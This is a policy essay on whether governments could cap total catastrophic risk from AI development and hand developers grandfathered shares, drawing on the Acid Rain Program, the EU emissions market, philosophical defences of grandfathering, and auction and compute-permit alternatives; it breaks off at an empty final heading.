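# Grandfathered emission allowances as a precedent for AI developers' shares of catastrophic risk

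## How emission allowances work, and what a developer's risk share would be

Grandfathering, in environmental regulation, means giving existing polluters free permits in proportion to their activity before the rule. Governments have often started cap-and-trade systems this way. These systems fix a total amount of pollution, divide it into permits and let firms trade them. If governments capped the total risk of catastrophe that AI development may create, someone would have to decide how much of that total each developer may use. Governments could copy the pollution markets and give today's leading AI developers shares based on their past activity. No government has tried this, so the evidence has to come from emissions trading, mainly from the US Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990 to cut sulphur dioxide from power plants, and the EU Emissions Trading System, which has limited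 carbon dioxide since 2005.

### The parts of a cap-and-trade system

The regulator sets a cap, say 980 tonnes a year for a region with two power plants, and issues 980 allowances. Each allowance lets its holder emit one tonne (one short ton in the US programme). Each plant measures its emissions and, after the year ends, surrenders one allowance for every tonne it emitted. A plant without enough allowances pays a heavy penalty. Plants can sell any allowances they have left over or bank them for a later year.

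Trading matters because some plants can cut emissions more cheaply than others. If allowances sell for $20, a plant that can remove a tonne for $8 gains by removing it and selling the allowance, while a plant that would have to spend $50 gains by buying one. The cuts are made where they are cheapest, and the total stays at 980 whichever plants make them.

The cap limits total emissions, so the scheme reduces pollution only if the cap is low enough. Congress set the sulphur dioxide cap to cut emissions by about half. In the EU, regulators at first issued too many allowances and the price crashed; they later tightened the cap. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, says emissions covered by the EU scheme have fallen by roughly 47% since it began, though the cap may not have caused all of the fall.

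### Three ways to hand out the allowances

Dallas Burtraw and Karen Palmer, economists at the research institute Resources for the Future, describe the options for distributing allowances in *Market Mechanisms and Incentives* (2003), the proceedings of a US Environmental Protection Agency workshop. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) gives formulas for the two options that give out allowances for free.

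Under grandfathering, a firm receives allowances A = γ × H, where H is its emissions or activity in a past baseline period and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that scales the total across firms down to the cap. Bornstein and Bedi use past emissions for H. According to Burtraw and Palmer, the Acid Rain Program based allowances on each plant's generation in a base period.

Under a benchmark allocation, a firm's allowances are A = O × B × C. O is the firm's output, B is a standard emission rate for everyone in the product area, and C is an "assistance factor" that the regulator can raise for firms likely to move abroad or lower as a punishment. The EU bases B on the cleanest tenth of producers, while California used 90% of the average rate. A dirty plant and a clean plant with the same output and assistance factor get the same allowances.

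When the government auctions all allowances, no firm receives any free. Each firm pays P × E, the allowance price times its emissions, and the government keeps the money.

Suppose the region has a coal plant that emits 1,000 tonnes a year and a gas plant that emits 400, each producing 1,000 megawatt-hours. With C at 1, reaching a total of 980 tonnes requires a γ of 0.7 or a benchmark of 0.49 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Suppose also that at a price of $20 the coal plant cuts to 600 tonnes and the gas plant to 380.

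| Method | Coal plant | Gas plant | Government receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | gets 700, sells 100, earns $2,000 | gets 280, buys 100, pays $2,000 | nothing |
| Benchmark | gets 490, buys 110, pays $2,200 | gets 490, sells 110, earns $2,200 | nothing |
| Auction | buys 600, pays $12,000 | buys 380, pays $7,600 | $19,600 |

Grandfathering is worth $14,000 a year more to the coal plant than an auction, and that difference is the price of 700 allowances. Pollution is the same in every row because the example assumes what economists call the independence property, which means that with free trading, who first receives the allowances does not change who ends up emitting. This assumption is weakest in the benchmark row, because a plant whose allocation follows its current output can get more allowances next year by producing more.

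The benchmark formula also has no built-in cap. If both plants double their output, O × B × C doubles too, and the regulator must cut B or C to hold the total at 980. With grandfathering, the baseline is fixed in the past, so the total doesn't change.

Burtraw and Palmer, in the EPA volume, report that economists overwhelmingly prefer auctions. With an auction, customers see the cost of pollution in the price of electricity, and the government can use the revenue to reduce other taxes. Free allocation has been easier to pass. They argue this is because it creates owners of a valuable asset who will speak up for it, while the benefits of an auction are spread too thinly to have a constituency.

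### From tonnes to probabilities

A catastrophic risk budget would cap the total probability of catastrophe that AI development may create in a given period. A risk share would be the part of that budget one developer may use.

The ceiling is a familiar idea. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls it a risk tolerance, the aggregate risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems, and recommends stating it as probability times severity per unit of time. The paper argues that regulators should set it, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does when it requires that catastrophic failures occur less than once per billion flight hours. At the time, it found no AI developer that had explicitly set such a number for itself. Dividing the ceiling into shares is less familiar. *CENTRY* (2026) has a total budget equal to the sum of smaller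 budgets for the datasets, hardware and models inside a single AI system, whereas risk shares would add up across rival firms.

The budget also needs a definition of catastrophe, because every later number depends on it. Anthropic, a leading developer, has proposed a draft US bill that would let the government block a model only if the danger were foreseeable, imminent, and large enough to cause over $1 billion in damage or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Other writers use "catastrophe" to mean human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI. A limit of 0.1% per year might be strict for the first kind of event but reckless for the second.

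Assume, only to show the arithmetic, that developers may together create a catastrophic risk of 0.1% a year, or one chance in 1,000. Developer X, with a 40% share, would be allowed to create 0.1% × 0.40 = 0.04% a year, or one chance in 2,500. Developers Y and Z, with shares of 35% and 25%, would be allowed 0.035% and 0.025%. Under grandfathering, X would get its 40% share because it accounted for 40% of frontier activity in the baseline period. Frontier activity means building or running the most capable models, by whatever measure the regulator picks. At year's end, an assessor might put X's actual risk at 0.03%, and X could then sell the remaining 0.01 percentage points or save them for later years.

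The analogy with emissions is weaker here because the probability of a catastrophe can't be measured directly. A developer whose annual risk was 0.4%, ten times its share, would still avoid a catastrophe in 249 years out of 250 on average. Compliance would depend on estimates made in advance, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) lists the extreme difficulty of making them among the arguments against relying on numerical limits.

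### When risks add up and when they don't

Tonnes add exactly. Probabilities add only roughly, and the whole scheme leans on that "roughly". If the three developers' risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the year is

1 − (1 − 0.0004) × (1 − 0.00035) × (1 − 0.00025) = 0.09997%,

against a plain sum of 0.1%. The sliver in between comes from years with more than one catastrophe, which a plain sum counts more than once. At this scale it is negligible, so a developer could sell 0.01 points to a rival and leave the total where it was.

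The shortcut of adding risks together fails when the risks are large. Three independent risks of 30% sum to 90%, but the chance that at least one comes true is about 66%. Adding risks across years also overstates the total, though only slightly when the risks are small. A budget of 0.1% a year, fully used for ten years, comes to just under 1%.

The developers' risks may also not be independent. For example, all three might rely on the same flawed safety test, so that if one has a catastrophe the others do too. In the extreme case, the total risk is only the largest single risk, 0.04%. A regulator who adds up the shares would then overstate the total and leave some of the budget unused, but the cap would still hold, because the probability that at least one of several events happens can never exceed the sum of their separate probabilities.

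The dangerous error is to underestimate the total risk, which happens when an assessor estimates each developer's risk as though the others did not exist. These estimates leave out any catastrophe that needs two developers, such as one in which a criminal combines two companies' models, or X skips a safety check because Y is about to overtake it. If such joint catastrophes have a probability of 0.02%, the true total can reach 0.12% while every developer stays within its share.

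Measuring only *marginal* risk, meaning what a model adds to the dangers already present, would be even worse. If two developers release equally dangerous models, each adds nothing given the other, so their marginal risks sum to zero. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved how to measure risk in a way that stays comparable between developers and still captures accumulation across the whole field.

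### A ceiling for each company, or one for all

The closest thing to a numerical risk limit on AI developers comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and policy scenarios about advanced AI. It sets out what the group calls tentative proposals for "pacing", which means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable systems develop. Under the last and most ambitious option, the government would appoint outside risk assessors with the same access as employees, average their estimates for each company using fixed weights, and enforce a rule such as "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month".

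The group reached the 1% figure by working backwards. It supposes that, at full speed, AI would take a year and a half to go from fully automating coding to outdoing top human experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover along the way. A good regime might bring that down to around 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. The group says this works out to roughly 1% a month for each of three frontier companies. The figures are consistent, since three companies over eighteen months make 54 company-months, and 54 independent risks of 1% give a total of about 42%. The group calls the threshold "enormously high" in one sense, compared with the aviation standard.

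But the 1% carries the three inside it. Under an equal ceiling for each company, the permitted total depends on how many companies there are:

| Companies at the frontier | Permitted total per month | Permitted total over 18 months | Each company's equal part of a fixed 3% monthly budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 17% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 42% | 1.0% |
| 6 | 5.9% | 66% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 84% | 0.3% |

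The totals assume that the companies' risks are independent and that every company uses its full ceiling. Going from three companies to six raises the permitted chance of takeover from well under half to about two thirds. A developer could double its allowance by splitting its frontier work between two subsidiaries, unless the law counted them as one. The same problem applies to the risk tolerance that Campos and colleagues describe. If no regulator acts and five developers each adopt society's whole tolerance as their own, society ends up with about five times the risk it meant to accept.

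A shared budget closes this gap because each newcomer's share comes out of the other companies' shares. A government could get the same result by lowering every company's ceiling whenever another company joins the frontier, but that would be a shared budget split equally. The leading company would presumably object to getting the same share as a company with a tenth of its activity. So a government that limits total risk has to decide how to divide it, as the designers of emissions markets had to decide how to divide allowances.

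Most current proposals avoid the question of how to divide risk among developers, because they look at one company or one model at a time, as Anthropic's draft bill does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) for legislation on risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators, the speed of AI self-improvement and the pace of the frontier. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), his outline includes safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance their models further.

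A few writers propose cap-and-trade schemes for AI, but they would cap computing power or electricity instead of risk. Christoph would cap the computing power available for high-stakes training runs and require developers with weaker safeguards to hold more permits for the same run. He expects auctions to raise revenue. In "Plan A", the AI Futures Project's scenario of an international deal, governments cap the production of computing hardware and robots and sell permits to the highest bidder. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) likens this scheme to a tax on capital that pays for a universal income. One commentary on the scenario, *Plan A by AI 2040*, calls the national caps the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. Bornstein and Bedi come closest to proposing free shares for existing firms. They would give AI companies free benchmark allowances for the power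 used in running models, to keep the companies from moving abroad, but their aim is efficiency and they leave training uncapped.

No risk-share scheme is in force anywhere. In the United States, AI legislation "has largely stalled", according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Searches of preprints, the wider web and the news on 4 December 2026 also found no published proposal to grandfather shares of AI risk. Any claim about how such shares would work is therefore an inference, drawn mostly from evidence about power plants and factories.

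## The case for basing shares on what developers already do

A defense of grandfathered AI risk shares has to draw on pollution policy, where people have defended free allowances on four grounds. Free allowances win the consent of firms that could otherwise block the rule. They protect people who invested in good faith before anyone had announced a cap. They are easy to administer, because the regulator can look up old records without deciding who deserves what. And long use of a shared resource may give the user some moral claim to go on using it.

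These arguments apply fairly well to AI. Suppose Developers X, Y and Z together create a catastrophic risk of 0.2% a year, in proportion to their 40%, 35% and 25% of frontier activity, and the government wants to reduce it to 0.1%. Under grandfathering, each would have to halve its risk. If the government split the budget equally, X would have to cut its risk by 58% and Z by only 33%. In an auction, X would have to buy the right to do what it now does for free. X would presumably fight either of these rules harder than it would fight grandfathering, and it has the most money to do so.

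The Acid Rain Program is a good test of the arguments because public records show which allowances each power plant received and under what rule.

### How Congress divided the sulphur allowances

Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides react in the atmosphere, and it can fall hundreds of miles from its source. In 1985 electric utilities produced about 70% of American sulphur dioxide, nearly all of it from coal. Since 1971 federal rules had limited new coal plants to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million Btu of heat from fuel, but they left existing plants mostly to the states. This gave owners a reason to keep old plants running. By 1985, generating units that did not meet the 1971 standard produced 83% of the sulphur dioxide from power plants.

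Congress failed to pass acid rain controls in the 1980s. In *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy* (1998), the MIT economists Joskow and Schmalensee trace the deadlock to three men. John Dingell, who chaired the House committee in charge, feared that any clean air bill would tighten car emission limits and hurt Michigan. Robert Byrd, the Senate majority leader, came from West Virginia, which mined high-sulphur coal. Ronald Reagan opposed new environmental regulation generally. By 1989 George H. W. Bush had replaced Reagan, and George Mitchell of Maine, who wanted acid rain controls, had replaced Byrd. The law passed in 1990. Schmalensee helped prepare the Bush administration's proposal and Joskow advised the EPA on the regulations, but their account of how Congress shared out the allowances is unflattering.

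Phase I of the programme ran from 1995 to 1999 and covered the 261 dirtiest large generating units, which the statute listed by name. They correspond to 263 boilers and turbines in the EPA's data. Together they received about 5.7 million allowances a year. The basic formula for each unit was

allowances = 2.5 pounds per million Btu × average yearly fuel use in 1985–87,

converted into short tons. Three invented units show what this formula rewarded:

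| Unit | Fuel burned per year, 1985–87 | Actual emission rate (pounds per million Btu) | Past emissions (tons) | Allowances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 trillion Btu | 5.0 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| B | 40 trillion Btu | 3.0 | 60,000 | 50,000 |
| C | 24 trillion Btu | 5.0 | 60,000 | 30,000 |

Plant A polluted far more than plant B but got the same number of allowances because it burned the same amount of fuel. B and C polluted equally, but B got more allowances because it burned more fuel. Congress thus based allowances on past fuel use and gave nothing extra to plants that had polluted more per unit of fuel. The formula combined the frozen baseline of grandfathering with the common standard rate of benchmarking. Because it counted fuel rather than electricity, a plant that wasted heat got more allowances per kilowatt-hour than an efficient one.

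Using the Phase I model would avoid the obvious problem with grandfathered risk shares, which is that they could reward the most reckless developer. Each developer's share would equal its past activity, perhaps measured by computing power, times a standard risk rate applied to everyone. A careless developer and a careful one with the same computing power would get the same share, so the careless one would have to cut its risk by more. Larger developers would still get larger shares.

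### Bonuses, an auction and a ratchet

Congress modified the formula. It added 200,000 allowances a year for units in Ohio, Indiana and Illinois, worth $40 million a year at the expected price of $200 a ton. It set aside another 3.5 million over the five years for utilities that installed scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the exhaust and so let a plant keep burning high-sulphur coal. Two Wisconsin units were on the Phase I list although their owners had retired them in 1988, so the owners received allowances for units that no longer emitted anything.

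The law also made the EPA withhold 2.8% of every unit's allowances and sell them at a small yearly auction, returning the proceeds to the units in proportion to what it had withheld. The auction guaranteed a source of allowances for independent power producers and fast-growing utilities, which had worried that established utilities would hoard theirs and refuse to sell at any price. A risk budget could include the same kind of auction, which would take little from today's leaders. But 2.8% of a 0.1% budget is a risk of about one in 36,000 a year, and a newcomer might need far more than that to train a single competitive model.

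From 2000, Phase II extended the cap to nearly every fossil-fuel unit in the country and set it at about 9 million tons a year. Its core rule based each unit's allowances on its 1985–87 fuel use, multiplied by 1.2 pounds or the unit's actual 1985 emission rate, whichever was lower. Among units already below the 1.2-pound standard, those with higher past rates therefore got more allowances for the same fuel use. A unit at 0.8 pounds got two thirds as many as a unit at 5 pounds, which was a poor reward for being clean early. The final law softened this by giving many of the cleaner units about 20% more than their old rate implied.

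The Phase II rules contain about 30 provisions over eight dense pages, including exceptions so narrow that only one beneficiary qualifies. One covered states with more than 25% population growth and 30 million kilowatts of capacity, a description that fit only Florida. Another covered small old units at utilities with fewer than 78,000 customers and capacity within a certain range, which fit only the city of Springfield, Missouri. North Dakota's power plants got their own clause, and a senator from the state chaired the environment committee.

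A clause that Joskow and Schmalensee call the ratchet kept the special provisions from wrecking the cap. It required the EPA to scale nearly all allocations down to a fixed total, so whatever one firm gained by lobbying came out of other firms' allocations. When the EPA calculated the ratchet in 1992, the cut came to 9.6%, though most of the people involved had expected less than 5%. Some bonuses were exempt, and the yearly total for 2000–2009 reached about 9.4 million allowances, compared with 8.95 million afterwards. But on the whole, lobbying moved allowances between firms and left the total close to where Congress had set it. A government that gave away AI risk shares would want the same clause, with the total risk budget fixed first and any extra share for one developer taken out of the others' shares.

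### Who did well out of it

Joskow and Schmalensee compared the Phase II allocation with what plausible alternative rules would have produced. One was a proportional cut, the purest form of grandfathering, which shrinks every unit's past emissions by the same percentage. Another was the "simple rule", which applies the core formula described above without special provisions and scales the result up slightly to fill the cap. The table gives their figures for existing units in thousands of tons.

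| Type of unit (pounds per million Btu) | Past emissions | Simple rule | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty (1.2 or more) | 13,004 | 5,375 | 4,745 |
| Moderate (0.6 to 1.2) | 2,793 | 2,881 | 3,186 |
| Clean (below 0.6) | 363 | 394 | 864 |

The dirty units received allowances for little more than a third of their past emissions, while the clean ones received allowances for more than twice theirs. Units that burned almost only gas had emitted 4,000 tons and received 50,000 allowances, nearly all of which they could sell.

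Congress never held a recorded vote on the allocation, so Joskow and Schmalensee simulated votes, assuming that members would back whichever rule gave their state more allowances. The simple rule beat the proportional cut by 70 to 24 in the Senate and 303 to 126 in the House. They call the proportional cut a "political nonstarter", because too many states that were already fairly clean would have had to cut as deeply as Ohio. They also estimate that, without trading between states, the proportional cut would have cost about 30% more than the cheapest possible allocation, while the simple rule or the final law would have cost 5 to 10% more.

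The final law did reasonably well in the same exercise. Against the simple rule, it won the Senate by 50 to 44 and lost the House by 209 to 220. If members ignored differences smaller than 5%, it won both, by 40 to 24 and 170 to 113. These hypothetical votes are a rough tool, as Joskow and Schmalensee admit. Real members trade favours across bills, and they would have been reluctant to offend the committee chairman over a few extra tons.

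Joskow and Schmalensee's results complicate the argument that free allowances win over opponents. The states that had fought acid rain laws hardest did worst. West Virginia received about 94,000 fewer allowances a year (18%) than the average of three benchmark rules would have given it, and Pennsylvania about 88,000 fewer (14%), while California received three times its benchmark. Ohio, Indiana and Illinois did better in Phase I, and Joskow and Schmalensee suggest that some coal states preferred scrubber subsidies and help for miners to allowances. In their statistical analysis, states with high emissions tended to lose in Phase II, while politically important states, such as large swing states, tended to gain. No simple theory of interest-group politics fitted the data well.

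Opponents of acid rain controls had already lost the White House and the Senate leadership when Congress divided the allowances, although Dingell still chaired the House committee. The free allowances, expected to be worth about $5 billion a year in total, then gave a broad majority a reason to accept the deal. It is less clear that they won over the most determined opponents. If AI followed the same pattern, the leading developers would get generous shares only while they could still block the law. Once they couldn't, a legislature might well favour the many smaller firms and the states that host them.

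### Cheap where good records exist

The administrative argument is stronger. Congress used 1985 emission rates because a federal research programme had already compiled good data for that year. The EPA could calculate the allocation for 3,842 existing and planned units in what was essentially a large spreadsheet. Nobody had to judge which utility needed electricity most or had behaved best.

Grandfathering saved administrative work only where emissions records existed. Factories, smelters and other smaller sources emitted about 30% of the sulphur dioxide, but Congress left them out of the programme apart from a voluntary option, partly because no one had baseline figures for setting their allowances. The special provisions also added work, since the EPA needed three internal teams to agree on what the allocation clauses meant. There is no equivalent of the 1985 emissions data for AI risk.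 Computing power and revenue are better recorded, which is probably the main reason a regulator would use them.

### Does using something first give a right to it?

Consent and convenience are practical reasons for grandfathering, but in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, the philosopher Bovens (2011) finds them a little shabby on their own. He compares them to the reasons for making concessions to the Mafia. Nobody calls such concessions fair, even when the alternative is worse. He thinks grandfathering also has a moral argument, which he bases on John Locke's account of how common land becomes private property.

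In Bovens's simplified version of Locke's theory of property, people may fence off part of an unused common if they leave enough and as good for everyone else and take no more than they can use. Some people take large plots, while others take small ones or none. When land starts to run short, the community stops any further fencing. The resulting holdings are unequal but fairly acquired. Bovens applies the same reasoning to the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. In his account, early factories used some of it, harmed nobody and made many people better off. By the time the capacity ran short, those users had acquired claims in proportion to their use.

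Nobody limited emissions before they became harmful. Bovens replies to this objection with an example of orchards that turn out to be draining a shared water source. The farmers would have to cut back, but few people would conclude that every resident now deserves an equal share of the fruit. Most would give some weight to investments that people made while they were doing no harm. Bovens also points out that when fish stocks fall, the EU takes account of how much each economy depends on fishing when it sets national quotas, rather than allowing an equal catch per person.

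Bovens also sets limits on the argument. If the US once emitted 100 times as much per person as India, it would border on "moral madness" to fix that ratio for ever. He contrasts this with a lake where the authorities license the existing boats and admit no more. Newcomers miss out on a hobby they could pursue on other lakes, whereas countries that can't emit miss out on industrialisation, which affects everything. He also borrows Robert Nozick's case of a desert where every well dries up except one. The owner may have a right to profit from the well if his good care kept it going, but not if he was merely lucky. Bovens concludes that a claim from past use weakens when it shuts others out of something vital and the holder can't point to good stewardship.

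Applied to AI, this argument gives the leading developers less than they might hope for. On Bovens's account, only harmless use creates a claim, and the cut-off comes when the harm began, whether or not anyone had noticed. Training a model would therefore count towards a share only if the model did not itself carry a serious risk of catastrophe. A Lockean baseline period would fall early, perhaps before some of today's leaders had done much. If keeping a claim depends on stewardship, a developer's safety record should matter at least as much as its size.

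Schuessler (2017), in *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering*, argues that Bovens's Lockean justification for grandfathering fails even for emissions, and defends the practice on other grounds.

### The cost of changing course

Knight (2014), in *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering*, argues that people who have built their lives around high emissions lose more when they must cut to a given low level, and that this loss is one reason among others to let them emit somewhat more. His argument does not rely on the idea that past use earns anything.

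Knight imagines two equally rich parties. High emits 10 tonnes, Low emits 5, and together they must come down to 10. Equal shares of 5 would make High cut 5 tonnes and Low cut nothing. Knight would give High 6 and Low 4, so that High cuts 4 and Low cuts 1, which spreads the burden more evenly. He then adds a third party, Poor, who has a stronger claim than either because extra emissions do the most good for someone with little. High's past emissions still give it some claim to a larger share than Low, even though both get less than Poor. His real-world example is Australia, which emitted about twice as much per person as Germany at a similar standard of living. A common limit of 6 tonnes per person would cut Australian emissions by 67% and German emissions by 33%. Knight suggests limits of 8 and 4 instead.

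The usual objection is that grandfathering rewards the people who caused the problem. Simon Caney, whom Knight quotes, wrote that it "seems perverse" and has "very little, if anything, to recommend it" as a matter of justice. Critics like Caney object that it gives large entitlements to rich polluters and small ones to poor people who polluted little. That objection seems right against a rule based only on past emissions. It mostly doesn't apply to Knight's version, because he expects poor countries' needs to outweigh almost any claim a rich country has, and he uses grandfathering mainly to divide what remains among the rich. But this also means that past emissions don't determine very much in his version.

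Another objection, from the philosopher Axel Gosseries, applies more directly to AI. He holds that people who should have seen that the old arrangement was illegitimate can't claim compensation when it ends. Knight answers that ordinary people in rich countries did not choose their country's energy system and can't easily see the harm that their own emissions do. That is a fair excuse for ordinary people but a weak one for a company's executives, who choose what to train and can read the risk assessments. Knight's argument also rests on the welfare of individual people, and a company has no welfare of its own. The losses that would count fall on its employees, customers and investors, and a government could compensate some of them without giving the company a larger share of risk.

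The example of fisheries suggests that shares based on past use can be defended without a theory of fairness. Fishers who expect their past catch to count toward their share will buy better boats and learn the waters, because a later auction won't take away the return on that effort. If they also hold a lasting share of the total catch, they gain when the fish recover, so they have reason to support a tight limit and report neighbours who cheat. AI developers with tradable shares of a risk budget would also have a reason to report rivals that exceeded theirs. But they would have no comparable reward for supporting a tighter budget, because a catch limit can rise as the stock recovers, while a risk budget need not grow when developers behave well.

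### The nearest argument in AI

In their cap-and-trade proposal of January 2026, Bornstein and Bedi reject as unfair the idea of giving every company the same number of free allowances for running its models. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, far more than a newer company such as Harvey AI. With equal allowances, the largest firms would probably have to limit how many people they serve. Bornstein and Bedi would instead base each company's allowances on the number of computing operations it uses, multiplied by a standard amount of power per operation.

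That argument supports basing shares on what developers already do, but it isn't enough to justify grandfathered risk shares. Bornstein and Bedi want to cut energy use and let efficient small companies earn money by selling spare allowances. Their allocation doesn't take catastrophic risk into account, and they think a cap that covered training would be harsh and unrealistic. They also reject pure grandfathering, citing research that it does less to encourage investment in efficient technology and that policymakers don't prefer it.

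Their own model gives a reason to think again about that last choice. A company chooses the number of operations x. More operations improve its results, with diminishing returns that depend on a number k, and each one costs a to run. Without a scheme, the company's best choice is

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

If each operation also uses up an allowance worth b, the best choice falls to

x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)).

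For instance, with k = 1, a = 1 and b = 3, use falls from 1 to 0.5. The number of free allowances does not appear in the formula. It affects only how many allowances the company buys or sells, which is the independence property.

But this result assumes a fixed allocation, while the one Bornstein and Bedi propose grows with the company's use. If current use sets the allocation, a company exactly as efficient as the benchmark gets enough extra allowances to cover each operation it adds, so the allowance price cancels out and, in the example, its use goes back up to 1. A more efficient company would run even more than it did before the scheme. Basing the allocation on an average of recent years, as the EU does, would delay this effect but not remove it. The scheme would still encourage companies to use less power per operation, which is much of what Bornstein and Bedi want. For a cap on risk,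 however, it would be a serious flaw, since a developer could enlarge its share by doing more of what the government was trying to limit. A share based on a fixed past period avoids this problem, which is a solid technical point in favour of grandfathering.

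## The cases against: make developers pay, or refuse a cap shared among today's leaders

People who object to free shares for the leading AI developers disagree about the alternative. Some accept a cap on total risk but want developers to buy their shares or earn them by meeting a safety standard. Supporters of auctions argue mainly from economics. Others distrust any cap that the leading developers help to arrange, whoever pays for it. They argue from antitrust law, the history of cartels and the commercial interests of the companies now calling for a slowdown.

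### The public owns what the government would give away

A cap on pollution gives value to a right that used to be free. Economists who favour auctions argue that this value belongs to the public, because the public breathes the air and its government made the rule. On that view, free allowances give public property to private firms, much like giving away offshore drilling leases instead of selling them.

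Free allowances don't keep prices down for customers, at least in a competitive market. A firm that uses an allowance loses the chance to sell it, so it has reason to add the allowance price to its own price, as European electricity companies did, even if it got the allowance for free.

The argument carries over to AI and is stronger in one way. People who live near a power plant at least use electricity, but an AI catastrophe could kill people who have never used AI. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and Developer X holds a share of 0.04% a year. The expected harm is 0.0004 × $1 trillion = $400 million a year. Under grandfathering, X imposes this expected harm on the public and pays nothing. In an auction, X would pay the market price of its share. That price could be well above or below $400 million, because it depends on the size of the budget and what developers expect to earn,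 not on the harm.

If the catastrophe is human extinction, no payment could compensate anyone, and some people would say that a government should not sell the right to risk it. Supporters of auctions can answer that the budget sets the total risk allowed, so grandfathering the shares would permit just as much risk as selling them.

A government could also require developers to give up computing power instead of money. The AI Futures Project wants developers to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety research and another minimum to customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models who bears the burden of such a rule. His hypothetical lab starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. In his model, shifting computing power from customers to safety research, most heavily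 early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Customers lose services worth about two months of the lab's normal output.

Gan took the 75% from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and he says his figures describe that scenario rather than estimate real probabilities. More usefully, he finds that customers may be the wrong people to charge. In one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of spending on computing power is for uses other than serving paying customers, and on those figures it is cheaper to take the computing power from capability research. Either way, a regulator would have to distinguish safety research from capability research, and the two often overlap.

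### Permits that cost more for careless developers

Christoph's plan for computing-power permits, which he published in February 2026, is the most developed proposal for making AI developers pay under a cap. Under his cap on computing power for high-stakes training runs, independent evaluators give each developer a multiplier that reflects its safeguards and the risk of misuse:

permits needed = computing power × multiplier.

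Under Christoph's proposal, developers could trade permits. Random audits and escalating penalties are meant to make cheating cost more than complying. He would spend the auction revenue on audits, evaluation facilities and other safety work in countries that lack them. He takes risk weights from banking, where regulators require banks to hold more capital against riskier loans.

Christoph gives no worked figures, so these are invented. Two developers each plan a training run of 100 units of computing power. The careful one has a multiplier of 0.8 and the careless one has 1.5. At $1 million per permit, the careful developer pays $80 million for 80 permits and the careless one pays $150 million for 150. Matching its rival's safeguards would save the careless developer $70 million, so it would gain if the safeguards cost less than that.

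Because of the multiplier, the cap limits risk-adjusted computing power, while the actual amount can vary. With 250 permits on sale, developers could use 312 units of computing power if everyone's multiplier were 0.8, but only 167 if everyone's were 1.5. This brings the scheme close to a catastrophic risk budget. If each permit stands for a risk of 0.0004%, the 250 permits make up a budget of 0.1%, and the two developers, with 230 permits between them, create a risk of 0.092%.

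That result holds only if the multipliers are proportional to the real risks. If the careless developer is actually ten times as dangerous as the careful one, its multiplier should be 8, and its run carries a risk of 0.32%. Total risk is then about 0.35%, three and a half times the budget, and the regulator still has 20 permits to sell.

The same weakness explains why *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends against using computing power to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. It describes training compute as a very imperfect proxy for risk, less closely tied to it than a model's capabilities are. Christoph concedes that compute is not the same as harm, and that developers might split their work into pieces to stay below the threshold. He replies that computing power is at least metered, logged and billed, and that an imperfect price is better than none. That seems right for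 a charge meant to encourage caution, but it is less convincing for a limit that developers must not exceed.

### Would the most reckless bidder win?

The most serious objection to an auction is that developers bid what they expect to earn if all goes well. A developer that thinks its model is safe will bid more than an equally able rival that has doubts, even if the rival is right. The prospect of a disaster doesn't hold bids down much, because a company that a catastrophe would destroy can't pay for most of the damage. Christoph counts it as a strength that trading sends scarce computing power to its "highest-value uses", but those are the uses most valuable to the buyer. Gan cites work by Guerreiro and colleagues showing that taxes fall short when developers hold different beliefs about risk. An auction price acts much like a tax, so it would probably have the same problem.

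Multipliers are one reply. Suppose the careless developer expects to earn $200 million from its run and the careful one $150 million. If both needed 100 permits, the careless developer could offer up to $2 million for each and outbid the careful one, which could offer $1.5 million. With the multipliers, the careless developer needs 150 permits and can offer only $1.33 million each, while the careful one needs 80 and can offer $1.88 million, so the careful one wins. But if the careless developer expected to earn $300 million, it could again offer $2 million and win.

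Another reply is to make developers pass a safety test before they can bid. Recent industry proposals include a test but no auction. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes a plan from OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, that would require a company to prove it had protected against the risks of one tier of capability before moving to the next. It also reports that Amodei prefers capability thresholds, set by a regulator, to a limit on computing power. A test like this doesn't reward wealth or past size, but without a shared budget, total risk still grows with the number of developers that pass.

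The objection also applies to grandfathering. If developers can trade their free shares, the reckless developer can buy them from the others for the same price it would have paid at auction. A government could ban trading, but then nobody could correct the original division of shares.

Assessors will make mistakes, and an auction would tend to favor developers whose risk they underestimate. Such a developer needs fewer shares for each model, so it can afford to pay more for each share. If assessors could measure risk perfectly, it wouldn't matter who won, because a share of 0.04% would permit the same risk whoever held it. Screening bidders helps only if it catches something that the risk estimates missed.

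### The call to pace the frontier

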